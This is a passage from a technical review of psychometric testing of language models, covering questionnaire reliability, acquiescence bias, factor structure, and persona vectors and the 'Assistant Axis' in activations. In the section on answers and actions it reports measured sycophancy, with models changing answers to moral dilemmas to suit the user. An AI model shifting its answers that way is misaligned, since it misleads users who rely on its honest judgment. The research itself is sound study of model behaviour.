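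Validity is a harder requirement. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different traits agree much less. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted the correlation between the two inventories to average at least 0.40 higher for the same trait than for different traits.

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
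|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The base models fail completely. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones do better, which is the best evidence that questionnaire scores improve as models do. But the traits still overlap. Subtracting the two columns gives an average correlation between supposedly different traits of about 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.42 even for GPT-4o.

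The scores also related to the other tests much as they do in people. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with how highly it rated achievement as a value. But the other tests were also questionnaires, so a model could reproduce these correlations just from what it knows about people. In a separate experiment, the researchers used trait adjectives to prompt models for nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the measured score. In the models tested further, the prompts also had this effect on the social media posts they wrote.

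Each model's 1,250 response profiles come from giving that model different prompts, so the reliability and validity figures describe how consistently it can portray different people. They don't show that its default persona has a measurable personality, or that the inventory can distinguish between models.

### Agreement whatever the item says

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an item whatever it says. Reverse-keyed items make it possible to measure. Let F be a respondent's average raw answer to the forward items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before anyone turns those answers round. On a five-point scale with its midpoint at 3,

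trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A trait pushes F and R apart, and a bias moves them together.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to every item | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Describes an extravert consistently | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Describes the same extravert but tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Answers 2 to every item | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A model that answers 4 to everything scores exactly 3 on a balanced scale, as if it were moderately extraverted, kind and anxious. On an unbalanced scale where a fraction p of the items are reverse-keyed, it scores 4 − 2p, which is 3.6 when a fifth are reversed and 4 when none are. A researcher could make this model look more or less extraverted just by changing the share of reverse-keyed items.

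An average score similar to people's is poor evidence that a model has a human-like trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people's average Big Five scores in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a respondent who ignores the content of the questions can easily score in that range.

Sühr and colleagues' 2023 study had already found this bias by comparing three models with more than a million people who took a 50-item Big Five test online. Their index is twice the bias defined above, so after halving it, the bias was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and up to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the human average was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89 per cent of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

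### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used the same logic to investigate why models' scores differ. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models. They assigned no personas, started a new conversation for each item and set the temperature to zero. Each model counted as one respondent, and the comparison sample was 20,993 people.

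Suppose that across respondents the trait has variance T and the bias has variance B, that the two are independent, and that there are enough items for random error to average out. F and R then each have variance T + B, and their covariance is B − T, because the trait enters them with opposite signs. Their correlation is

ρ = (B − T)/(B + T)

so the share of the variance that comes from bias, B/(T + B), equals (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which gives bias shares of 9 and 84 per cent. Over all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out only lowered the models' correlations from between 0.61 and 0.81 to between 0.55 and 0.74.

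Some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so an eagerness to agree, learned from training to please users, does not readily explain the bias. Among open-weight models, larger ones showed only slightly less bias, and the correlations were not statistically significant. On the personality and risk scales that have both forward- and reverse-scored items, the average bias of proprietary models was 0.23 in size, compared with 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human profile (where 1 is a gap between forward and reverse scores as wide as the whole range).

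Bias can produce high reliability. Meyer and colleagues added 24 self-report scales and behavioural tasks about risk, and compared the share of reverse-keyed items in all 29 instruments with how closely models' answers to different items agreed. The correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, agreement fell to about zero. The pattern held in ten prompting conditions, including shared conversations and reversed answer scales. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't help because the bias remains mixed with the trait. Meyer and colleagues suggested reversing it for half the items, which nobody had yet tested.

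This doesn't overturn the reliability results of Serapio-García and colleagues. The IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of positively and reverse-keyed items, so a steady preference for one end of the scale would have lowered their alphas. The high values must come mostly from answers that follow the items' content. The results differ because Serapio-García and colleagues changed the persona within each model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models without assigned personas. A model may portray a shy person and an outgoing one consistently while its default persona barely differs from another model's on any trait the inventory measures.

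The 81 to 90 per cent figure is also a share that depends on which models are in the panel, and most of these were small open-weight models. The correlations were weaker but still positive among the ten proprietary models, which were too few for a separate estimate.

Balanced keying also doesn't correct for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A respondent who marks 5 for "I am kind" and 1 for "I insult people" gets a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0, whether the answers are true or just flattering. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism than their base versions. Developers train assistants to be kind and calm, so such scores may be partly accurate, but we need evidence from behaviour to tell how accurate they are.

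### Whether an item means the same thing

Comparing a model's score with a person's assumes measurement invariance, the property that a test relates to its traits in the same way in both populations. For a single item, the relation is the factor model with an intercept a added:

x = a + λt + e

where x is the answer, t is the trait, λ is the loading and e is error. Invariance requires that, at any given trait level, answers have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose an item follows x = 1 + 0.5t in people and x = 2 + 0.5t in models. A person and a model who both have a trait level of 4 would then answer 3 and 4, and a comparison of averages would report a difference in the trait where none exists. If the loading were zero in models, their answers would carry no information about the trait at all.

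The standard check is confirmatory factor analysis. Exploratory factor analysis estimates a loading for every item on every factor. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. Software estimates the remaining loadings and the correlations between factors, calculates the correlations between items that these estimates imply, and compares them with the data. If two extraversion items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate at 0.56. If a kindness item has a loading of 0.6 on agreeableness, and agreeableness correlates with extraversion at 0.2, the kindness item should correlate with the first extraversion item at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.1. An observed correlation of 0.5 would count against the specified structure.

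Fit indices summarize such discrepancies over all the items. By a common rule, the comparative fit index (CFI) should be at least 0.95 and the root mean square error of approximation at most 0.06. If the structure fits in each group separately, the researcher forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the error variances, and checks at each step whether the fit gets worse. If the loadings are equal, the researcher can compare how the trait relates to other things in each group. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts.

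### Looking for five factors

The early studies did not get as far as comparing groups. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory, to three models playing 100 personas. No model's answers formed the five blocks of items that human answers form. The table gives the results for fresh conversations, with alpha and the one-trait fit averaged over the five traits.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, each trait alone | CFI, all five together |
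|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five test. All three models would have passed on alpha, although none of them fits the structure that alpha depends on. The human data also missed the threshold for fit, but came close to acceptable when the analysis included three narrower facets within each trait and a factor for acquiescence. That version of the analysis produced no solution for the models.

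Sühr and colleagues took their personas from Serapio-García and colleagues, so the two studies differ less in how they make a model vary than in what they check afterwards. Serapio-García and colleagues treated factor structure only as an exploratory extra. The studies also used different inventories and models, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that PaLM may simply have been better at imitating a human population.

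In 2024, Peereboom and colleagues compared 365 people with three GPT models on a 60-item HEXACO inventory. The confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5's answers gave correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and the analysis for GPT-4 did not converge. The fit for the human data was only mediocre, with a CFI of 0.75. However, each model's sets of answers differed only by chance and temperature, so there was little reason to expect traits in them. A second questionnaire, on dark traits such as sadism, was published in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, and those models' answers to it had no common factors to extract. Familiarity with the older inventory could explain the difference. Lin also warns that published items appear word for word in training data.

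In the same year, Petrov and colleagues found that reliability depended on the kind of persona the model was given. Nearly all scales were acceptably reliable when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given 150 generic biographies, but only three or four of 13 were when the models were given 1,000 profiles built mainly from the demographics of real survey respondents. Answers from the demographic profiles also leaned towards desirable traits. It is hard to infer character from age, occupation and income, so the models may have defaulted to playing a generally pleasant person.

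The largest recent test, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues' *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), covers 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Differences that small can still be real. If the rest of the variance were independent noise, averages of 100 scores per model would have a reliability of 0.76, according to the formula for alpha. But the differences would matter little in any one exchange.

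The five factors did not appear in that study either. Four of the traits merged, with correlations of at least 0.92. If all four correlate at 0.92, a single axis accounts for 94 per cent of their variance, so reading the four scores separately adds little information. Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that training had moved scores towards socially desirable traits, which could help to explain the merger. If models differ mainly in how favourably they describe themselves, their scores on all the desirable traits will rise and fall together.

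*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a milder form of this when 37 models stood in for survey respondents. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in the models than in people. The models did reproduce the human structure of a work-performance questionnaire. But on a 17-item scale of work engagement, their factors had an average congruence of 0.859 with the human ones, compared with 0.764 by chance, and only 27 of the 37 models did significantly better than chance.

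Bai and colleagues reply that confirmatory factor analysis is the wrong test for simulated people. Human populations often fail it too. In one comparison of countries, the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90. To pass, a model would have to resemble people more closely than some human groups resemble each other, and a pass-or-fail test can't detect gradual improvement. They propose checking whether simulated populations reproduce the way traits change with age. Their objection to strict cut-offs is fair, and the human results in these studies support it, but it doesn't explain why four traits correlate at 0.92. It also applies only to simulation, where the goal is to imitate a human population, and doesn't support reading an inventory as a description of the Assistant.

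### Answers and actions

Even a perfect factor structure would only show that a model's answers are consistent with each other. When Han and colleagues tested whether those answers predict actions, the significant links went in the same direction as in humans only about as often as expected by chance. They ran each model 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In a bias test, it paired words for social groups with pleasant or unpleasant attributes. To measure honesty, the researchers asked how confident the model was in an answer, then asked again when it reviewed that answer. Half of these questions contained invented names. To measure sycophancy, they checked whether the model changed its answer to a moral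 dilemma to suit the user.

Agreement with the direction found in humans ranged from 45 per cent for neuroticism to 62 per cent for agreeableness, and no trait was clearly different from 50 per cent. The gap between scores and behaviour was clearer with the prompt to be agreeable, which changed the scores but hardly changed the behaviour. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from a model's responses whether it had been given that prompt. Depending on how they worded the persona, the coefficients were 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. A persona high in self-regulation also changed the questionnaire scores but left risk-taking almost unchanged.

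The regressions on default personas have a weakness that the persona experiment avoids. A single model's trait scores vary only across its 27 runs, so the regressions test whether runs with slightly higher reported agreeableness also had slightly more sycophancy. Much of that variation may be noise, whereas human studies compare people whose personalities really differ.

Another objection is that broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, where correlations rarely exceed 0.20. Members of the same group addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared the Big Five with questions about the task at hand, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. They tested 11 models on four tasks, first with the questions and the task in one conversation. On three of the tasks, the specific questions predicted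 behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40, within the range found in people. The correlation was highest for honesty, at 0.67, and lowest for the card game, at 0.22. On the fourth task, a bias test, it was −0.59, meaning that models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more of it.

Big Five scores correlated with results on the three tasks at no more than 0.07. With about 54 observations for each of 11 models, the pooled standard error is roughly 0.04, so a correlation as strong as the 0.20 found in humans would have shown up. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

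When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, however, the model can see its earlier answers and may simply act in line with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the two in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour collapsed for sycophancy. It survived for implicit bias, where behaviour was almost identical between conversations, and for honesty, where behaviour was partly stable. Prompting the model with a persona made its self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not bring its behaviour into line with them. A developer who wants to predict a deployed model's behaviour needs the result from separate conversations, because users do not begin by giving the model a questionnaire.

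### Tests made for models

Sühr and colleagues argue in a 2026 essay that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests for it instead. They compare the current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. In their view, anyone who uses a test on a population other than the one it was calibrated on has to validate it again. Zierahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), after checking models' test responses against six defining characteristics of personality and finding none fully met.

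Adapting human items for models can improve their content validity, meaning how adequately they cover the trait as it might apply to a model. In the study of 244 models, experts' original human items did not reach sufficient content validity, but adapted versions could. For example, "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a system that cannot attend one. However, the merged traits and the 3 per cent figure came from the inventory that had done best on content validity, so better wording did not bring back the five factors.

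Designing new tests for language models is also difficult, because test makers need a representative sample and it is unclear what one would be for models. Sühr and colleagues note in their essay that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from the same few pretrained ones. New models also arrive faster than anyone can calibrate a test. But researchers can intervene on a model in ways they never could on a person, for example by changing the order of the options and asking the same model again, or by controlling what it learned in training. Some groups have begun to write questionnaires specifically for models.

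Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too soon that models have no stable dispositions, since the problem may lie in the questionnaires. Researchers who still use a human inventory can make their results less misleading by choosing scales with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, reporting the averages for each separately, and stating whether the rows of data are personas, runs or models. If the forward and reverse items give different profiles, neither profile reliably describes the model.

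## Finding the main axes in a model's activations

Many models give questionnaire answers near one end of the scale, whatever the item. Activations have no answer scale, so researchers can look for the main axes of persona in them without that bias. They build a vector for each of several hundred traits or roles, then apply principal component analysis to the set.

### A vector for one trait

The usual recipe comes from Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, who introduced "persona vectors" in 2025. To build one for impoliteness, a researcher writes a few pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair tells the model to be rude and the other tells it to stay polite. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for rudeness. The researcher discards answers that did not follow the instruction and calculates

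v = h₊ − h₋

where h₊ is the mean activation at one layer over the tokens of the rude answers, and h₋ is the same mean for the polite ones.

This method needs little text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the original protocol, using 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction to get 100 answers. It also had the judge score coherence, because an average over nonsense is meaningless. The method does require the model to follow instructions to show a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in two open models, and one refused every instruction containing the word "evil", which left nothing to average. A map built this way can therefore lack traits that the model refuses to act out.

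Asking the same questions on both sides keeps the topic out of the vector, but careless filtering can reintroduce it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first reflecting the topic and the second reflecting rudeness.

| Question | Rude answer | Polite answer |
|---|---|---|
| About cooking | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| About tax | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

The rude answers average (3, 3) and the polite ones (3, 1), so the trait vector is (0, 2), which does not depend on the topic. If the judge rejects the rude answer about tax, the rude average becomes (5, 3) and the vector becomes (2, 2), which reflects cooking as much as rudeness. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its partner scores below 50. In the example, this removes both tax answers, and the cooking pair alone gives (0, 2) again.

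### From single vectors to a persona space

Lu and colleagues adapted this method to the 275 roles of their persona space, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A role such as editor has no natural opposite, so they computed each role vector as a plain average of activations, then subtracted the average of all the roles to get a contrast.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted each role's 1,200 responses by how fully the model took on the role. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI, while in partial role-play it presents itself as an AI but shows some of the role's traits. The researchers discarded the rest, averaged full and partial role-play separately, and kept each average based on at least ten responses. For the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, using each of four neutral instructions (such as "Respond as yourself")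 and no instruction.

One role can therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The analysis covered 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

Four components explained 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Even 19 is a small number, since reaching 70 per cent would have taken well over 200 components if the 377 Llama vectors had pointed in random directions.

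Other sets of persona vectors also concentrate in a few directions. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, built vectors for eight styles of reasoning, such as planner and verifier, and measured their effective rank, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues. It is 8 if all eight directions matter equally and 1 if a single direction accounts for everything. In four models, the effective rank ranged from 1.85 to 3.74.

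### What the components contrast

The numbers in one model's activations do not correspond to those in another's, so a cosine between Qwen's first component and Llama's would be meaningless. Lu and colleagues instead calculated each component's cosine with every role vector, which gives a list of loadings, and then correlated the lists from different models.

The first component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Qwen's and Llama's second components correlated at 0.89, but neither correlated above 0.61 with Gemma's. Qwen's and Llama's third components correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either. The table gives some of the roles with the most extreme loadings. It omits Gemma because two tables in the paper conflict on which list of roles belongs to the chat model and which to its base version.

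| Component | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, wanderer, trickster / evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith / interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second | swarm, hive, egregore / procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm / teenager, amateur, fool |
| Third | caregiver, counselor, empath / hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger / robot, mathematician, virus |

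(An egregore is a spirit that arises from a group's shared thoughts.)

The default Assistant is extreme on the first component but fairly ordinary on the next nine. Lu and colleagues measured its distance from the nearer end of the range the roles cover, as a fraction of that range, so 0 is the edge and 0.5 is the exact middle. The distance was 0.03 on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine.

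The Assistants also differ from model to model. The traits closest to the default activation included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and strategic, patient and diplomatic for Llama.

### The same procedure with traits

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using pairs of instructions as in the original recipe. Each trait had 2,400 responses, half meant to express it and half to suppress it. The trait space was more compact than the role space. Four components were enough to explain 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama needed seven.

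The first component broadly contrasts conscientious traits with impulsive ones, and its correlation between every pair of models is above 0.81. The correlation is highest between Gemma and Qwen, at 0.93, where the component contrasts calm self-control with edginess. In Llama, the contrast is closer to agreeableness against antagonism, with "diplomatic" and "supportive" at one end and "petty" and "bitter" at the other. The later components also matched better across models than those for roles, with all correlations on the first three at least 0.70. This may be because a trait vector is the difference between two sets of answers by the same model, which removes any model-specific patterns common to both.

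The desirable end again resembles the Assistant, but this contrast does not come first in every set of trait vectors. Geng and colleagues extracted 385 trait vectors from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The first component, intellectual refinement and competence, accounted for 37 per cent of the variance, and the second, interpersonal warmth, for 22 per cent. The two studies used different models and lists, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

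Standard principal component analysis can give different axes depending on which pole of each trait the researcher treats as positive, so anyone repeating a trait run should also check the effect of reversing signs. The method subtracts the mean first, and the mean changes when a trait vector is reversed. Take two invented trait vectors, (3, 1) for "tidy" and (3, −1) for "punctual". Their mean is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so all the variance lies along the second number. If the researcher had listed "unpunctual" instead, its vector would be (−3, 1) and the mean would be (0, 1). Subtracting that leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with all the variance along the first number. The main axis has turned 90 degrees, although the model is the same. Skipping the subtraction avoids the problem, because reversing a vector doesn't change the squares and products of its numbers, which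 then determine the axes.

### Seventy per cent of what?

The variance shares above describe differences between role averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between single responses. As an invented example, suppose the activations for single responses have a total variance of 100 from three independent sources, with 10 coming from the role, 60 from the question and 30 from everything else, such as the wording of a particular reply. Every role answers the same questions, so the question contributes equally to every role vector, and subtracting the mean removes it. Averaging 1,200 responses per role shrinks the remaining 30 to 30/1,200, or 0.025. The variance between role vectors is therefore almost exactly 10, and components that capture 70 per cent of it capture 7 per cent of the variance between single responses.

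The measured share on ordinary chat is 19.4 to 33.6 per cent, which is higher than in this example but still far below 70 per cent.

Even this range does not estimate how much of a model's activity concerns persona. The model was acting as the Assistant throughout, so part of the variance along these components probably comes from the topic of the request. A request for a poem may move the activations towards the bard, and a request for code towards the engineer, without any change of character, because bards and engineers write about different things.

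### First component or contrast vector

Having found the default at the edge of the first component, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis in a different way:

a = d − m

where d is the mean activation of the default Assistant and m is the mean of the vectors for full role-play. In the middle layer, the cosine between this contrast vector and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so this is strong agreement, but the two are not interchangeable. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of 45 degrees, which leaves about half of the contrast vector's squared length outside the first component.

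Principal component analysis uses only the roles, so the default Assistant may not lie at the end of the leading axis. For example, suppose four roles lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the Assistant lies at (0, 4). The first component runs along the first coordinate, where the roles vary most, and the Assistant falls in the middle of it. The contrast vector is (0, 4), at right angles to the first component.

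Something similar happened in a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest and the default was not at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast vector for repeating the work on other models. The choice of roles can also change which axis comes first. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 75 roles, ranging from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and its first component ran from individuals to institutions.

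Accounts of the study do not always make this distinction. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the authors work, calls the leading component itself the "Assistant Axis" in its announcement. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues no longer describe the axis as the leading component.

The contrast vector is easy to reproduce because it depends only on two averages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B with 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Two independent runs in English had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and the smaller version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis. Axes built in other languages matched the English one less well. Yoo and colleagues drew their roles at random from the original list, so this agreement shows that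 the axis is stable under sampling, but not whether it would hold for a different kind of list.

### Where the axis comes from

Developers create the Assistant in post-training, so post-training might also have created the axis. Lu and colleagues tested this on the base version of Gemma, which has had no post-training. They fed the chat model's responses to the base model, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default Assistant's text again fell at one end of the first component.

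They also found a cosine above 0.99 between the two models' vectors for each role, but if the vectors still include a large part common to all roles, that part will dominate the cosine. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 even though the parts specific to each are unrelated. The components are better evidence because the analysis removes the common part first.

The base model read the text but did not write it. The result therefore shows that pretraining alone is enough for a model to distinguish a reviewer's prose from a bard's, along nearly the same directions as the chat model does. It doesn't show that the base model would produce such characters by itself, or that it has any concept of an AI assistant.

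Steering base models gives more direct evidence of where the axis comes from. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had those models complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models gave more supportive and professional occupations, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious purposes. They also described the speaker as having more agreeable traits, such as being friendly and helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that associations such as being an AI develop later.

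Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) without using borrowed text. They worked with successive copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B that its developers had saved during pretraining and released. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the story. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, though the humour vector had barely any effect even at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished chat model.

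This is good evidence that post-training reuses the character-trait directions that pretraining created. However, it concerns four traits chosen in advance, so it doesn't show whether or when distance from the Assistant becomes the largest difference between personas in that model.

### Testing the axis by steering

A direction can correlate with a persona without having any influence on what the model writes. Herrmann and colleagues found an example when they used activations along their eight reasoning vectors to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The predictions were no clearly better than those from random directions, so the names of the vectors could not explain the success. Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone. Lu and colleagues did this at a middle layer, for every token:

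h ← h + αsâ

where h is the activation, â is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the Assistant.

The experiment used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, because unsteered models tend to accept these roles while still presenting themselves as an AI. Each role had four instructions and five questions about identity, including "Who are you?", and a judge decided who seemed to be answering. All three models took on a new identity more often when steered away from the Assistant. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma more often took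 on non-human identities, and Llama did both equally often.

Stronger steering away from the Assistant end often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be how the average role-player sounds. The choice of roles may partly explain the style, since the axis points away from the mean of a set that includes ghosts, wraiths and leviathans. Very strong steering can also push activations outside the range the model was trained to handle. Steering towards the Assistant end had the opposite effect on personas and made the models more resistant to misuse.

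These experiments establish that the axis influences which identity a model adopts, but they cover only the leading direction. Lu and colleagues interpret the other components by the roles and traits at their ends, and acknowledge that a rigorous interpretation would need separate steering experiments.

A direction that can be measured reliably may also have little effect when used to steer a model. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) extracted vectors for six occupational roles 30 times each, in two small models. Every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. Adding the vector raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but by at most 7.0 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation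 of the role.

Lu and colleagues also tracked models' positions on the axis during conversations in which another language model played the user. Qwen stayed close to the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, and moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The last user message predicted the position of the next reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but not how far that reply had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues interpret the movement as drift away from the Assistant persona. Some of it could instead reflect the subject matter, just as a request for a poem might change a model's position on the persona components.

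### Choices that could change the map

The choice of layer seems to matter least for the leading axis. Lu and colleagues found a cosine above 0.60 between the contrast vector and the first component at every layer of all three models. In Qin and colleagues' study, the average position of the roles rose from individuals to institutions at 59 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and at all 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers usually fix a layer about halfway through the model before seeing the results, as *Persona Matters* (2026) does for all its traits. The later components could be more sensitive to the choice of layer, since they agree much less between models.

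The choice of tokens matters much more. *Persona Matters* lists three options: averaging over the prompt, averaging over the response, or taking only the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues built their axis from activations at the role prompt and again from averages over the responses. Both versions ordered the roles well, but the cosine between them was only 0.160. Two studies of the same model could therefore order personas similarly but report almost unrelated directions.

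Averaging activations over responses also mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of the words it uses. To separate them, Qin and colleagues had the models process the same text after different role prompts. The roles stayed in a similar order along the axis, with rank correlations of 0.934 in Qwen3-8B and 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a related test that also varied tone and formality, they measured how much of the remaining variance along the axis came from the scale of the role. This share was 94 per cent in Qwen and 74 per cent in Llama at the role prompt, but fell to 4 and 15 per cent while the models processed identical text. A persona thus affects the activations beyond its choice of words, but the effect can be small. Repeating the test with Lu and colleagues' roles would show how much of the Assistant Axis depends on wording.

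Strict filtering made little difference in Qin and colleagues' test on Qwen, where the rank correlation was 0.947 with every response and 0.956 with full role-play alone. Filtering is a greater concern for roles that a model seldom accepts, because Lu and colleagues' rule allows a role vector to be an average of just ten responses. If the responses vary independently, the random error of that average is about 11 times that of an average over all 1,200. The ten responses may also come from an unusual selection of questions.

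Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtract the default Assistant's activation on the same question from each response's activation before averaging. This removes much of the effect of topic on the role vectors when filtering has removed different questions for different roles. If every role keeps every question, the subtraction doesn't affect a component analysis, because it shifts all the role vectors equally and centring removes the shift. The researchers also give more weight to responses with stronger role-play, which keeps partial role-play in the data without giving it a separate vector.

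The separate vectors for partial role-play need the closest checking. The judge distinguishes "fully pirate" from "somewhat pirate" by whether the model still presents itself as an AI, so including both adds variance along a direction very like the Assistant Axis. Qwen had 463 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles appear in both forms, and partial role-play makes up between 41 and 59 per cent of the vectors. If the two forms are a distance D apart on average, the split adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance, where p is the share of partial vectors. For Qwen, p(1 − p) is at least 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25.

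The split could therefore be part of the reason that similarity to the Assistant is the first component. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the trait analysis has no such split and its first component still has Assistant-like traits at one end. Rerunning the role analysis with only the full role-play vectors would show how much of the first component's lead comes from the split.

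## Deciding how many axes to keep and what to call them

It takes four components to cover 70 per cent of the variance between roles in Gemma and 19 in Llama. The 70 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 50 or 90 per cent would give different counts, so neither count can be read as the number of ways in which a model's personas differ. Principal component analysis produces axes until all the variance is covered. The researcher decides how many axes to keep, how to rotate them and what to call them, and each decision can change how many dimensions of personality a model appears to have.

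### A worked case with 134 adapters

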